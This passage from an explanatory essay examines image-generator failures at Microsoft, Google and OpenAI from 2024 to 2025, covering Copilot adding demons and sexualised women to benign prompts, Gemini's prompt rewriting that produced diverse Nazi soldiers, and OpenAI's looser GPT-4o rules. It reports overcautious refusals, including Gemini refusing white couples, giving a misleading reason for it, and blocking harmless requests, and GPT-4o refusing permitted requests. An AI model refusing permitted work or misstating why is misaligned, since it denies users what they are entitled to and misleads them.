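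On 6 March he sent two more letters, to Microsoft's board and to Lina Khan, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator. He told Khan that one of the most worrying risks was that the tool could "add harmful content despite a benign request from the user". *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024) quotes his main example, the prompt "car accident", for which the tool sometimes added a sexualised woman to the scene.

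The broadcaster CNBC, which first reported the letters, tried such prompts and got similar pictures. The table is based on accounts of CNBC's report and Jones's letters, including Windows Central's *Demons, Darth Vader mutilating babies, and sexualized women next to car crashes* and Business Insider's *Microsoft engineer sounds alarm on company's AI image generator* (2024).

| Prompt | What some of the pictures showed | Did the prompt ask for it? |
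|---|---|---|
| "car accident" | Women in underwear beside wrecked cars | No |
| "pro-choice" | Demons about to eat an infant; the film villain Darth Vader beside mutilated children | No |
| "teenagers 420 party" | Underage drinking and drug use | Partly, since "420" is slang for cannabis |
| Teenagers playing assassins with assault rifles | Armed teenagers | Yes |

Jones's complaint about benign requests is based on the first two rows. The last row is an ordinary filter failure, in which the system drew what someone had asked for, although news coverage treated all the rows as one scandal. The pictures of Elsa, the princess from Disney's *Frozen*, in the ruins of Gaza are also ordinary filter failures.

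Gizmodo's *Microsoft Copilot Generates Demons When Prompted for Abortion Rights Images, Employee Says* adds that its own staff couldn't reproduce the results. This is weak evidence against the results, because every picture is a fresh sample. If one in ten came out badly, a tester who made eight pictures would have a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of seeing nothing wrong. According to CNN, Jones told the board that he had found more than 200 "concerning images", but nobody can calculate a rate from that without knowing how many pictures he made in total.

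Jones wanted Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, or at least to market it only to adults and change its rating in Google's app store. His letter to the board, which Next (2024) published, also asked for independent investigations into the decision to keep selling the product and into how Microsoft handled reports of AI incidents. He said the company had refused to withdraw the tool.

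Microsoft said it appreciated Jones's testing and was committed to addressing employees' concerns, and it recommended its "robust internal reporting channels". Jones said he had already spent three months using those channels and had met the managers responsible for the product. He also said the Copilot team received more than 1,000 feedback messages a day and could investigate only the most serious. If so, a report of an occasional bad picture from the prompt "car accident" could easily have been lost.

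### How an ordinary phrase can produce a violent picture

"Car accident" doesn't specify whether anyone is there or what they are wearing, so the generator fills in those details from learned associations, as with the veterinarian's white coat. "Pro-choice" is even harder to depict because it names a political position, which has no visual appearance.

For an abortion slogan, the training pictures probably included marches and placards, along with posters by opponents who portray abortion as killing babies, sometimes with demonic imagery. The model didn't learn which side made which poster. For "car accident", one plausible source is the many advertisements and calendars in which lightly dressed women pose beside cars. Both explanations are guesses, because outsiders couldn't search DALL-E 3's training pictures as they could part of Stable Diffusion's.

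Even a rare association can show up quite often. Suppose 96% of the training pictures for a slogan show marches and 4% show horror propaganda. A model that copied those proportions would draw the propaganda 4 times in 100. Guidance, the calculation that pushes a picture towards its prompt, can increase that share. In an idealised version with strength *w*, each type of scene gets a weight of

p(scene | prompt)^w ÷ p(scene)^(w − 1)

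where p(scene | prompt) is the scene's share of pictures for this prompt and p(scene) is its share of all pictures. Say marches make up 1% of all pictures and demonic horror 0.01%. With *w* = 2, the marches get a weight of 0.96² ÷ 0.01, or about 92, and the propaganda gets 0.04² ÷ 0.0001, or 16. The propaganda now makes up 16 parts in 108, about 15% of the output. Guidance favours whatever is distinctive about a prompt, and demons are very distinctive. Real generators only approximate this formula, and the numbers are invented, but the calculation shows how a small amount of nasty material could become a regular nuisance.

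In *Microsoft engineer begs FTC to stop Copilot's offensive image generator*, an opinion piece for Tom's Hardware, Avram Piltch describes his own tests, which provide some evidence for learned associations. The prompt "video game plumber" produced copyrighted characters, and "Jewish boss" produced antisemitic stereotypes, including men playing with money. Piltch blames pictures from the web, which include racist memes. In both cases, the model probably drew whatever it had learned to associate most strongly with the words.

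OpenAI's choice of training pictures may have contributed. Bellingcat quotes the company as saying that, for DALL-E 3, it loosened its broad filters on sexual and violent imagery and relied instead on narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation. The quoted passage seems to concern training data. If it does, the model was trained on more mildly sexual and violent material than the old filters would have allowed, and a picture of a woman in underwear is mild enough to pass a filter for graphic content. OpenAI had a good reason to avoid broad filters, because a strict one had apparently made Stable Diffusion 2.0 worse at pictures of people.

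The model can't be the whole explanation. Jones told the Associated Press that people who used DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT wouldn't get the same harmful pictures, because OpenAI had put different safeguards around it. OpenAI had already told Bellingcat that Microsoft used its own safeguards. Better output filtering or prompt rewriting might explain the difference. If "car accident" is rewritten to specify two dented saloons, a wet road and a police officer, the model is less likely to add someone in lingerie.

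### What Microsoft's rules said

The tool's content policy in October 2023, as Bellingcat quoted it, banned anything that "praises, or supports a terrorist organisation, terrorist actor, or violent terrorist ideology". It's hard to say whether the Kirby pictures broke this rule. A strict reader could argue that a grinning hijacker celebrates the attack, but the joke depends on Kirby having no ideology. A version of the policy still online in 2026 also forbids any other use that "significantly harms" people or society, which could be read very broadly or very narrowly. Microsoft's list of blocked words showed that the company didn't want these pictures, but Microsoft never explicitly said so in its published rules.

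The antisemitic caricatures are a much easier case, because the rules were adequate but the filters failed to enforce them. 404 Media noted in 2023 that the tool's rules already prohibited hate speech, and the 2026 version forbids degrading or demeaning images of groups.

The policy doesn't clearly cover Jones's pictures, because it sets rules for users. It prohibits "the use of Image Creator to produce" various things, but a person who types "car accident" is using it to produce a picture of a car accident, so they have broken no rule even if the picture contains something the policy forbids. Gizmodo judged that the pictures violated Microsoft's Responsible AI guidelines, a separate set of principles for the company's own conduct. One goal Gizmodo quotes is to "minimize the potential for stereotyping, demeaning, or erasing identified demographic groups". Showing women in underwear when the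 user didn't ask for them is a fairly clear case of demeaning a group, though a company could always say it is still working to minimise this.

The cowboy cat broke no rule, so refusing it was over-blocking. Microsoft more or less conceded this in the tool's notice that "even safe content can be blocked by mistake".

### Blocking the phrase

Within days of Jones's letters, Microsoft blocked "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty". Stuff (2024) tried the phrases and confirmed that the tool refused them. The tool also refused to draw children or teenagers playing assassins with assault rifles. Nover reports in *Troubling images plague Microsoft’s Copilot* that Microsoft attributed the changes to continuous monitoring and "additional controls". Microsoft had also tightened the tool earlier in the year, when 404 Media linked it to sexual pictures of the singer Taylor Swift.

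The prompt "car accident" still produced violent crash scenes after the fix, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) and Neowin. Microsoft had blocked two slogans from opposing sides of the abortion debate but not this prompt, the main example in Jones's letter to the FTC.

The refusal came with a warning that "more policy violations may lead to automatic suspension of your access", according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images*. This makes sense for someone making hateful caricatures, but it blames the user for the generator's fault when someone types "pro-choice" expecting a picture of a placard. The warning did invite people to report mistakes.

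Blocking a phrase leaves the model's associations in place, and another phrase with a similar meaning may bring them up. 404 Media called Microsoft's approach "keyword whack-a-mole" after the company briefly banned the word "Disney" in response to fake film posters. A block also makes the fault harder to study. Jones and CNBC had a simple public test of whether Microsoft had fixed the problem: they could type "pro-choice" and look at the result, but after the block this showed only that the block worked.

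There is still a decent case for blocking the phrases. Microsoft didn't make DALL-E 3 and probably couldn't retrain it, and retraining would have taken OpenAI far longer than the few days Microsoft needed to block three phrases. A news story also leads many people to try the exact words it printed, so blocking those words stops a large share of the bad pictures when they are most frequent. Most people would also lose little by being unable to generate a picture of "four twenty" for a month.

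In the invented example above, 15 of every 100 pictures for a slogan are propaganda, so leaving the slogan blocked would stop those 15 but also the 85 acceptable ones. An output filter that caught 90% of the propaganda and wrongly withheld 5% of the rest would stop 13 or 14 bad pictures and about 4 good ones. It would also work on phrases that nobody had reported yet. Jones's examples suit this kind of filter well, because a demon eating an infant is visible in the picture whatever the user typed. Microsoft already had an output filter, but it had evidently missed such pictures, and improving it would take time. Blocking a phrase is best used as a temporary measure while the filter is being improved.

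The pictures of cartoon pilots need a different check because they contain nothing violent to detect. A model that examines the prompt and picture together, and has information about the September 11 attacks, might recognise the scene. OpenAI's later systems, which include a safety reasoning model, work more like this. Such a model would still need a rule on whether characters like Kirby are allowed in these scenes.

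Microsoft quickly lifted its ban on "Disney", but complaints about blocks on harmless requests continued. In December 2024, Windows Latest (2024) found that the tool was restricting prompts with phrases such as "short black hair", and suspected that it was reacting to any word that could be linked to race or colour.

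## Google Gemini, 2024: historical figures altered by hidden instructions

Microsoft's tool drew demons and underwear probably because DALL-E 3 had learned some bad associations. Google had nearly the opposite problem in February 2024. Its generator had probably learned quite accurately what German soldiers looked like in 1943, but other software changed requests before they reached the generator.

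### What the added words were for

Without correction, image generators tended to draw doctors and executives as white men, and criminals with darker skin. Luccioni, Akiki, Mitchell and Jernite measured this by prompting Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 for people in different professions. For prompts like "CEO" and "director", DALL-E 2 drew white men 97% of the time, according to href.leiden.digital's *See how biased AI image models are*, which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage. Robertson, in *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, cites a similar check by the Washington Post in 2023. The prompt "a productive person" produced only white people, nearly all men, while everyone shown for "a person at social services" appeared to be a person of colour.

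The generator was filling in what the prompt left out. One safety measure had made the problem worse. After OpenAI filtered graphic and explicit pictures out of its training data, it found that some models produced more pictures of men and fewer of women, presumably because the filter had discarded more pictures of women. OpenAI had to correct for that.

In July 2022 OpenAI announced a "new technique" for DALL-E 2, which applied whenever a prompt described a person, such as a "firefighter", without giving a race or gender. In OpenAI's internal tests, users became 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. If that means the share of users who said so rose 12-fold, it was at most one in twelve before. The company didn't explain how the technique worked.

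Users worked it out from pictures of signs. Richard Zhang of Adobe Research gave DALL-E 2 the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says", and it drew a Black woman holding a sign that read "BLACK". A similar request produced a woman with a sign reading "FEMALE", according to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022). Andy Baio, who had helped build the tool for browsing Stable Diffusion's training pictures, got signs with words such as "Africa" and "Asian". OpenAI's software had probably added a word to the end of the prompt, and the generator then wrote that word on the sign.

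OpenAI confirmed to New Scientist that it added a race and gender to "underspecified" prompts, "with weights based on the world's population". About six in ten people live in Asia, so strict weighting would make most of the firefighters it generated Asian. That may suit a worldwide audience, but it would look odd on a poster for a fire station in Reykjavik.

Offert and Phan (2022), in *A Sign That Spells*, objected that OpenAI had put words in the user's mouth and "did not fix the model but the user". This is accurate, because the model kept its old associations, and they returned whenever the software added nothing to the prompt. That may explain how the 97% figure arose despite OpenAI's measure. The study behind that figure also covered Stable Diffusion 2, released in November 2022, so its DALL-E 2 pictures probably date from after the measure.

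There is still a reasonable case for adding words to a user's prompt. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* points out that a chatbot usually doesn't know who is asking or whom they hope to see, so a varied set of pictures is more likely to include one the user likes. By late 2023, the language model GPT-4 was writing the prompts that DALL-E 3 received in ChatGPT, as described in OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), and Platformer noticed it adding gender and racial diversity.

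### The soldier and the senator

Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot at the start of February 2024, using Imagen 2. On 20 February, an X user posted Gemini's results for the prompt "generate an image of a 1943 German soldier". One soldier was white, one was black and two were women of colour, according to The Star's *Google rows back AI-image tool after WWII gaffe*. Someone at The Verge got similar results.

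The most detailed account of the cause comes from Solana, in *Google's Culture of Fear*, who interviewed Google employees without naming them. Google has described the mechanism only in general terms. If Solana's sources are right, the soldier request went through these steps:

1. The user typed the request, and Gemini recognised that it called for a picture.
2. Gemini passed the request to a smaller language model whose only job was prompt rewriting. Google had trained this model on examples that another language model wrote, following several pages of instructions about diversity.
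3. The small model turned the request into several more detailed ones. In Solana's example, "show me an auto mechanic" became an Asian mechanic laughing in overalls, an African American woman holding a wrench, a Native American mechanic in a hard hat, and so on. By the same pattern, the soldier would have become something like "a Black German soldier in a 1943 uniform" and "an Asian woman serving as a German soldier in 1943". (These two wordings are a reconstruction.)
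4. The system checked the new prompts against safety rules on subjects such as self-harm, children and real people. They broke none of them.
5. Imagen 2 drew what the new prompts described.
6. The system checked the finished pictures against the same kind of rules and sent them to the user.

Every part of the system worked as intended, including the generator, which followed its prompts closely. But nothing checked the picture against what the user had typed or against history.

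When Robertson asked for "a US senator from the 1800s", Gemini returned what appeared to be three women of colour and an Asian American man, and described the senators as "diverse". The first woman to serve in the Senate took her seat in 1922, and she was white. The instruction was meant to counter prejudice, but the picture shows a Senate open to people who were kept out of it, which Robertson says erases a real history of discrimination.

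Critics had posted Gemini images of mostly non-white Founding Fathers, but when Robertson asked for pictures of the Founding Fathers on 21 February, nearly all were white men. Google may have started making changes by then, or the prompt rewriting may have varied from one request to the next.

### White couples

Gemini also refused to draw white couples, though it drew Chinese and Black couples on request, according to a New York Times report in the Bangkok Post. In users' screenshots, Gemini replied that it couldn't draw people by "specific ethnicities and skin tones", in order to avoid harmful stereotypes.

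That explanation can't be right, because a rule against specifying an ethnicity would have blocked the Chinese couple too. A chatbot's explanation for a refusal is weak evidence, since a language model can write a plausible reason whatever the real cause. Platformer thought the refusals were more likely a bug than a policy.

Gemini's other refusals were inconsistent, and reporters at The Verge encountered different enforced policies in the same week. It wouldn't draw Vikings for one reporter but drew them for Robertson. It refused Robertson's request for an American president from the 1800s. On a desktop computer, it also refused to draw German soldiers of the Nazi period, while the mobile app produced them for Robertson's colleague.

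### Google's explanation and the pause

On 21 February Google acknowledged "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions" and added that drawing a wide range of people was generally a good thing. It didn't mention the refusals in that statement. The next day it stopped Gemini from making any pictures of people.

Google gave a fuller explanation on 23 February in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, a post by one of its senior vice presidents (Raghavan, 2024). Raghavan named two faults. The first was that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The second was that the model had become "way more cautious than we intended" over time and treated harmless prompts as sensitive.

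The first fault explains the images of soldiers and senators, and the second explains refusals like the one for Vikings. In both cases the system did not do what Google said it wanted. Raghavan wrote that someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that, so refusing to show a white couple was over-blocking.

Raghavan's explanation of the second fault, that the model became more cautious "over time", is incomplete. Gemini's picture feature was only three weeks old, and a model doesn't become more cautious by itself between updates. Someone must have changed the model, its instructions or its filters, unless "over time" refers to the months of development before the launch. Raghavan also didn't explain why the caution affected requests for white couples more than requests for Chinese ones. One innocent explanation, though only a guess, is that a classifier had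 learned to link the word "white" in requests about race with white supremacist material.

Demis Hassabis, head of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, called the feature "well-intended" but said Google had applied it "too bluntly", according to Mobile World Live. He expected pictures of people to return within the "next couple of weeks", according to Bloomberg's *DeepMind Chief Says Google’s Bungled AI Faces Feature Is Returning Soon*, but they took six months. The pause blocked far more than Microsoft's ban on a few phrases, because it stopped pictures of dog walkers and dentists as well as the soldiers. But if the rewriting step could affect any request for a person, Google had no short list of phrases to block.

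Pictures of people began to return at the end of August 2024 with a new generator, Imagen 3. Google's *New in Gemini* set these conditions:

- Only subscribers to the Advanced, Business and Enterprise versions got access at first, and only in English.
- Gemini wouldn't make photorealistic pictures of identifiable people.
- It wouldn't depict minors at all.
- It wouldn't draw "excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes".

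Most of these conditions address other risks, and none covers how Gemini should handle requests for pictures of a German soldier or a white couple. Google reported better sets of test prompts, red-teaming and "clear product principles", which may have covered such cases, but it didn't publish the principles in the announcement.

It is harder to say how well Gemini handles these requests in 2026. Google now builds its image models on Gemini itself, according to Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana* page, whereas the 2024 feature used the separate Imagen 2. A model that works with both language and pictures is more likely to use what it has learned about 1943 when it draws a soldier. That is a reason to expect better results, but testing it would mean requesting the soldier, the senator and the couples many times and counting the mistakes, because a few good pictures would prove little. Google can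 still misjudge a launch. In July 2026 it announced image generation for Google Earth and withdrew it a day later, according to *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation* (Schenck, 2026).

### Politics, bluntness or haste

Many critics blamed the company's politics. In *Google’s Woke AI Wasn’t a Mistake. We Know. We Were There*, Block and Reingold (2024) report that several former employees traced the failure to a culture that put diversity ahead of excellence. One of Solana's sources said the team spent "probably half of our engineering hours" on the diversity system. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, first suspected that Google was merely afraid of bad press. He became less sure when he saw that Gemini's written answers had the same slant. For example, it refused to write a brief in favor of fossil fuels, and it gave no clear answer when asked whether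 Hitler or the repeal of net neutrality had done more harm.

This reading best explains why the faults ran in one direction, above all why Gemini refused to draw white couples but would draw Chinese or Black ones. It also explains the written answers, which a step that rewrites image prompts can't. It explains the soldiers less well, because nobody who wanted to flatter minorities for political reasons would choose to draw them as Nazis. OpenAI had also been adding similar words to prompts since 2022, so the method wasn't unique to Google, though Thompson would probably reply that much of the industry shares the same politics. Some one-sidedness is also natural in a correction, since a designer who wants variety from a generator that draws white men 97% of the time has little reason to add the word "white".

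Margaret Mitchell, who worked on the study with the 97% figure, thought the aim was sound. She had co-led Google's Ethical AI team until the company fired her. She argued in Time that Google had foreseen the risk of showing too many white people but had taken a "one size fits all" approach to how people would use the tool. She thought designers should list the likely uses in advance, including historical pictures, and work out what the system should do in each. Her argument explains the soldiers and senators very well and fits what Raghavan and Hassabis said, but it doesn't explain the white couples, because that request had no historical context.

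Neither reading explains why Google released the feature in this state. The statistician Nate Silver, quoted in Stratechery, pointed out that asking for groups such as Vikings or ice hockey players is "the base case, not an edge case". A tester with twenty historical prompts would probably have found the problem in an afternoon. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the Google staff doing this work probably hadn't had the resources to do it properly in the time available. Google's later promise of "extensive testing" is consistent with his explanation.

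But Solana reports that colleagues had warned the team about "overdiversification" before the launch. If so, Google knew about the risk, and the fault lay with whoever decided to go ahead. The claim deserves some caution because it comes from anonymous staff who chose to talk to a fierce critic of the company.

The best-supported explanation for the altered pictures is a rule applied without regard to context, and they reached the public because of poor testing or a bad launch decision. Politics, or fear of being called racist, may explain why nobody intervened, but the evidence for this is much weaker, apart from Gemini's refusals to generate pictures of white couples, which Google has never properly explained.

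### One rule for every prompt

Suppose a rewriting rule makes 40% of the people in pictures white, whatever the request. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Request | White in reality | Drawn as white without the rule | Drawn as white with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives worldwide | 45% | 95% | 40% |
| German soldiers in 1943 | 99% | 98% | 40% |
| Courtiers of a Ming emperor | 0% | 2% | 40% |

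For the executives, the rule cuts the error from 50 percentage points to 5. For the soldiers it raises the error from 1 point to 59, and for the courtiers from 2 to 40. The rule helps only when the share it sets is closer to the true share than the model's own share is. No single share can meet that condition for both the executives and the soldiers, because the model was badly wrong about the executives and almost right about the soldiers.

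The rule can still look very good on average. If 98% of requests resemble the executives and 2% the soldiers, the average error falls from 49 points to about 6. A company that looked only at the average would think the rule worked, while users would share screenshots of the soldiers. OpenAI's 2022 measure would also miss the problem, because it tracked whether pictures included people of diverse backgrounds, and the pictures of soldiers did.

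If the rule applied only to prompts that don't specify race or gender, as OpenAI's did, it would still apply to "a 1943 German soldier." The date and the army establish both, but recognizing this requires some knowledge of history.

Rules that depend on wording can also miss the cases they were written for. In April 2024 Brookings, a US think tank, examined the rewritten prompts that ChatGPT sent to DALL-E 3. The phrase "a group of" seemed to trigger the wording about diversity. When a request for "rich people" left out that phrase, the rewritten prompt described elegant men and women in a ballroom and didn't mention diversity, even though wealth is a subject where one would expect stereotypes.

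An exception for historical subjects would help with the soldiers, but a school putting on a play about the Founding Fathers might want a poster with a mixed cast. The system could show users the rewritten prompt and let them change it, which would at least make mistakes easy to see and correct. Requests that mention physical traits raise a related problem, which OpenAI revisited in 2025.

More varied training pictures would address the cause. They could make the model's pictures of executives better reflect real executives without changing its pictures of soldiers, which no single rule can do. Adobe paid photographers to take thousands of pictures for its Firefly generator, but Platformer doubted that many companies would do the same, because they are reluctant to pay for content.

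## OpenAI, 2025: looser rules on offence and satire, then new limits

A year after Google's rewriting step gave people pictures they hadn't requested, OpenAI decided that ChatGPT should more often draw what people asked for, even if the picture might offend someone.

OpenAI's 2022 content policy for DALL-E 2 was very strict. It limited users to G-rated pictures (the American film rating for all ages) and banned violence, nudity, hateful symbols, politicians and anything that might shock or disgust people, including rude gestures. A picture of a birthday cake with human teeth would probably have broken the rule on disgust. Users also couldn't upload a photograph of someone without that person's consent.

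In May 2024 OpenAI published the first Model Spec, a document describing how it wants its models to behave. That version barred material unsuitable for "a professional setting", such as erotica, extreme gore and slurs. But in a note under the rule, quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content*, OpenAI wrote that it was exploring whether to allow such material "in age-appropriate contexts". In February 2025, in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI committed itself to letting people create "without arbitrary restrictions".

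### The rules for GPT-4o's pictures

On 25 March 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator, built into its GPT-4o model. *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (OpenAI, 2025) states the company's aim to "maximize creative freedom". Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X that the tool should make offensive things only when the user wanted them, and then within reason. Microsoft's tool failed that standard when it produced a woman in underwear for the prompt "car accident". The picture of Kirby in the cockpit would meet it if such an image counts as "within reason".

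OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) gives the detailed rules. For the DALL-E models, OpenAI had tried to block every picture of a public figure. It now allowed pictures of adult public figures, with the same limits as edits to a photograph of anyone else. It mentioned satire and political speech among the benefits. Public figures could opt out. The programmer Simon Willison called the new policy "much more permissive".

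OpenAI's launch post included a mocking picture of a real person. It showed Karl Marx hurrying through the car park of a huge American shopping mall with bags of luxury goods, in the style of a paparazzi photo. The picture is clearly satire, and Marx, who died in 1883, could not have opted out of being depicted.

OpenAI also allowed hateful symbols in critical, educational or neutral settings, as long as the picture didn't clearly praise an extremist cause. "Neutral" is difficult to judge, because the same plain drawing of a Nazi flag could illustrate a school worksheet or decorate a neo-Nazi's bedroom. Written answers are easier because the model can supply the context itself, while anyone can crop a label off a picture. In one example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the assistant quotes a line of antisemitic propaganda, labels it as propaganda and explains why it is dehumanising.

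The addendum generally permits violence in artistic or fictional settings but limits photorealistic graphic violence. On bullying, OpenAI admitted that some pictures would look cruel only to the person who received them. It relied partly on people reporting abuse.

### Jang's argument against refusing whatever might offend

Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour at OpenAI, explained the reasoning that week in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. She described a shift away from "blanket refusals" towards preventing real-world harm. Broad restrictions always feel safest to a company, she wrote, because its staff can easily imagine the worst use of a picture but find it much harder to imagine the jokes, lessons and inventions that refusals prevent. She also thought that "AI lab employees should not be the arbiters" of what people may create.

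Jang's best examples are requests about physical traits. The model had earlier refused prompts such as "make this person heavier" or "make this person's eyes look more Asian". She points out that these refusals implied that being heavy or looking Asian was offensive in itself. A heavy man who wants a cartoon that looks like him can fairly complain if the system will only make him thinner.

But "this person" may not be the user. An office bully could send the same request with a photograph of a colleague and get the same picture. The system can't tell the two requests apart without knowing who is in the photograph and where the result will go. Jang chose to allow both for adults, which avoids insulting the heavy man but also helps the bully. Jang was more cautious wherever children were involved.

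Her argument about unseen benefits has a weakness too. OpenAI doesn't see the benefits of pictures people never made, but it also misses most of the harm from the ones they did make, because a cruel cartoon in a private group chat rarely leads to a report.

The addendum also describes a new test for prompts that don't mention race or sex, which Willison thought the Gemini affair had inspired. OpenAI checked how often people in the pictures had the expected traits when the prompt implied them, as "The founding fathers" does. GPT-4o scored 97%, compared with 92% for DALL-E 3. On open prompts such as "a doctor", the share of individuals who appeared white fell from 90% to 67%, though 79% were still men. The model became more varied on open prompts and slightly more accurate on historical ones, a combination Google's rule had failed to achieve. If a user does specify traits, OpenAI wants the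 model to follow the request even when the result is historically wrong, which would allow the school's poster of a mixed cast of Founding Fathers.

OpenAI may also have had a commercial motive. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* suggests that competitors such as xAI, which restricted pictures less, were putting pressure on OpenAI. That pressure probably contributed to the change, but OpenAI was already considering looser rules in May 2024, three months before xAI's chatbot could make pictures.

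### Cats, children and assassinations in the style of Studio Ghibli

Most people used the new freedom to make pictures of their pets and families. Within a day of the launch, they were turning photographs into scenes in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio behind *Spirited Away*. *Inside the history of ChatGPT’s viral Studio Ghibli-style images* (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025) describes an entrepreneur in Germany who did this with a photograph of his cat and thought of hanging the result on his wall. Altman changed his profile picture to a Ghibli-style portrait.

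Other users did the same with photographs of atrocities, including the burning World Trade Center and the assassination of President Kennedy. The generator gave them the same soft colours and round faces as the cat, so they looked like stills from a children's film.

On 27 March the White House posted a cartoon in this style on X. It showed a real woman, recently arrested, weeping in handcuffs beside an immigration officer. The White House described her as a convicted drug trafficker. It didn't say how it had made the cartoon, although ChatGPT is the obvious guess. When people objected, a White House official replied that both the arrests and the memes would continue.

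The table compares these pictures with OpenAI's rules at the launch.

| Picture | Most relevant rule | Did the rule allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| A cat in Studio Ghibli's style | No styles of living artists, but studio styles are acceptable | Yes |
| A family photograph with a small child, redrawn | No edits to uploaded photographs of children | No |
| Kennedy's assassination as a cartoon | Violence is generally acceptable in artistic settings | Probably |
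| The weeping woman | No "clearly harmful imagery" of a real person | Unclear |

OpenAI meant to refuse requests for a living artist's style, but it told O'Brien and Parvini that it permitted "broader studio styles". Users were therefore not supposed to get the style of Hayao Miyazaki, the 84-year-old who co-founded Studio Ghibli and directed its best-known films, but they could get the studio's, and most people couldn't tell the two apart. The artist Karla Ortiz, who was suing other makers of image generators, called the trend exploitation of Ghibli's name and work to promote OpenAI's product. Josh Weigensberg, a lawyer, explained that copyright generally doesn't protect a style but can protect specific elements of a film, and he thought generated pictures might contain some of those.

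People also shared a 2016 clip in which Miyazaki calls an AI animation demonstration "an insult to life itself". It showed a writhing body that dragged itself along by its head, which reminded him of a disabled friend. He objected to the grotesque imagery and felt that whoever made it had no idea what pain was. The clip therefore doesn't show what he thought of the cat, though he also said he would never want the technology in his own work.

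OpenAI's rules forbade the family photograph more clearly than the assassination. At the launch, OpenAI didn't allow edits to photographs of children, and it had tuned its classifier to treat doubtful cases as children. Yet many parents posted Ghibli versions of their children that week. O'Brien and Parvini mention a version of "Disaster Girl", a famous photograph of a four-year-old smiling in front of a burning house. The system seems to have generated many pictures that the written policy forbade, and very few people minded. OpenAI had good reasons for the ban other than preventing this use.

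The cartoons of atrocities offended people but probably broke no rule, because they weren't photorealistic and didn't praise the killers. Their cheerful style caused the offence, and OpenAI had no rule against bad taste. Jang's argument supports not adding one, because she doesn't count discomfort alone as harm. Relatives of the dead may disagree, but a filter strict enough to protect them would also stop a student from making a comic strip about the 11 September attacks.

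### Satire or harassment

The White House cartoon is the hardest case. Like satire, it ridicules someone to make a political point. But people usually accept harsh satire of politicians because politicians have power and can answer back, whereas this woman was a private person in custody.

The cartoon became a taunt because the government that had arrested the person it showed was the one that posted it. An opponent of deportations could have posted the same cartoon as a protest, since a weeping girl in handcuffs would be the heroine of a Ghibli film. So it was probably both satire and harassment, and a filter that looks only at the picture would have had trouble recognising the harassment.

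OpenAI's rules for the generator didn't fit the case well. Its strongest safeguards for real people covered nudity and graphic violence, and the cartoon contained neither. The opt-out couldn't help much either, because it suits celebrities, whom the model can draw from a name. A private person is at risk from anyone who has a photograph of them, and has no reason to opt out in advance. One reader commenting on Jang's essay asked about opt-outs for "normal" people.

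The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells the assistant not to abuse or harass individuals "unless explicitly instructed to do so" in a context that breaks no other rule. Its example is a short, balding professor who asks for a roast (a string of comic insults). OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also describes someone who asks to be roasted. Both people have agreed to the insults, but the exception as written doesn't require the target's agreement, so it could also cover a user who wants to insult a neighbour. OpenAI could fix this by limiting the exception to people who ask to be insulted themselves, with a separate allowance for satire of public figures.

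The rule that best fits the cartoon was the ban in OpenAI's usage policies on sharing its output to bully or harass others. The ban applies to whoever publishes the picture, so OpenAI could have enforced it only against the White House and only after the post appeared, and there is no public sign that it tried.

### Whether OpenAI should have loosened the rules

Jang expected people to accuse OpenAI of lowering its safety standards, and thought this would be unfair to her colleagues' work. Others supported her. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Willison (2025) singled out her point about lab employees as the one that resonated with him. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz took "a firm stand against the Fun Police" in *Fun with GPT-4o image generation*. He accepted that sexual deepfakes (fake pictures of real people) can hurt the people they depict, but argued that good tools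 for making them had existed for two years and had done little harm.

Mowshowitz's claim about harm is doubtful. Fake sexual pictures of Taylor Swift had spread widely in early 2024, and "little harm" overall can still be serious harm to the people in the pictures. His broader complaint about refusals is stronger, because ChatGPT still blocked too much under the looser policy. In OpenAI's tests before the launch, the full system refused about a fifth of the permitted requests in a difficult set on violence, abuse and hate. Altman also admitted that week that ChatGPT was refusing some pictures it should have allowed.

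On the other side, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) warned that an easier, more powerful and less censored tool would worsen fears about deepfakes. It was sceptical of the opt-out, which politicians had apparently either declined or not heard of. Ortiz's objection concerned artists' livelihoods, which no rule on offensive pictures would have addressed.

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, said of AI models, "They do not understand context," in a June 2026 BBC report republished by Capital FM as *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*. If she is right, Jang's approach has a serious problem, because a rule that allows a swastika in a history lesson but not in propaganda depends entirely on context. A ban on all swastikas is cruder but much easier to enforce. Chowdhury probably overstates the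 point, since OpenAI's safety reasoning model does take some account of a request's purpose. But the model can use only what appears in the conversation, and for the picture of the weeping woman, the most important fact was who would post it.

Jang's argument is strongest for symbols, physical traits and tasteless cartoons, where a refusal usually protects no particular person. It is much weaker for pictures of private people, who had no say in being depicted. OpenAI soon faced the same problem with video and added new limits there.

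### Sora 2: from opt-out to opt-in

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025. It generated short videos with sound and came with an app for sharing them. Users could put living people in a video only if those people had opted in, but they could include famous characters unless the companies that owned them had opted out. Users could also include historical figures.

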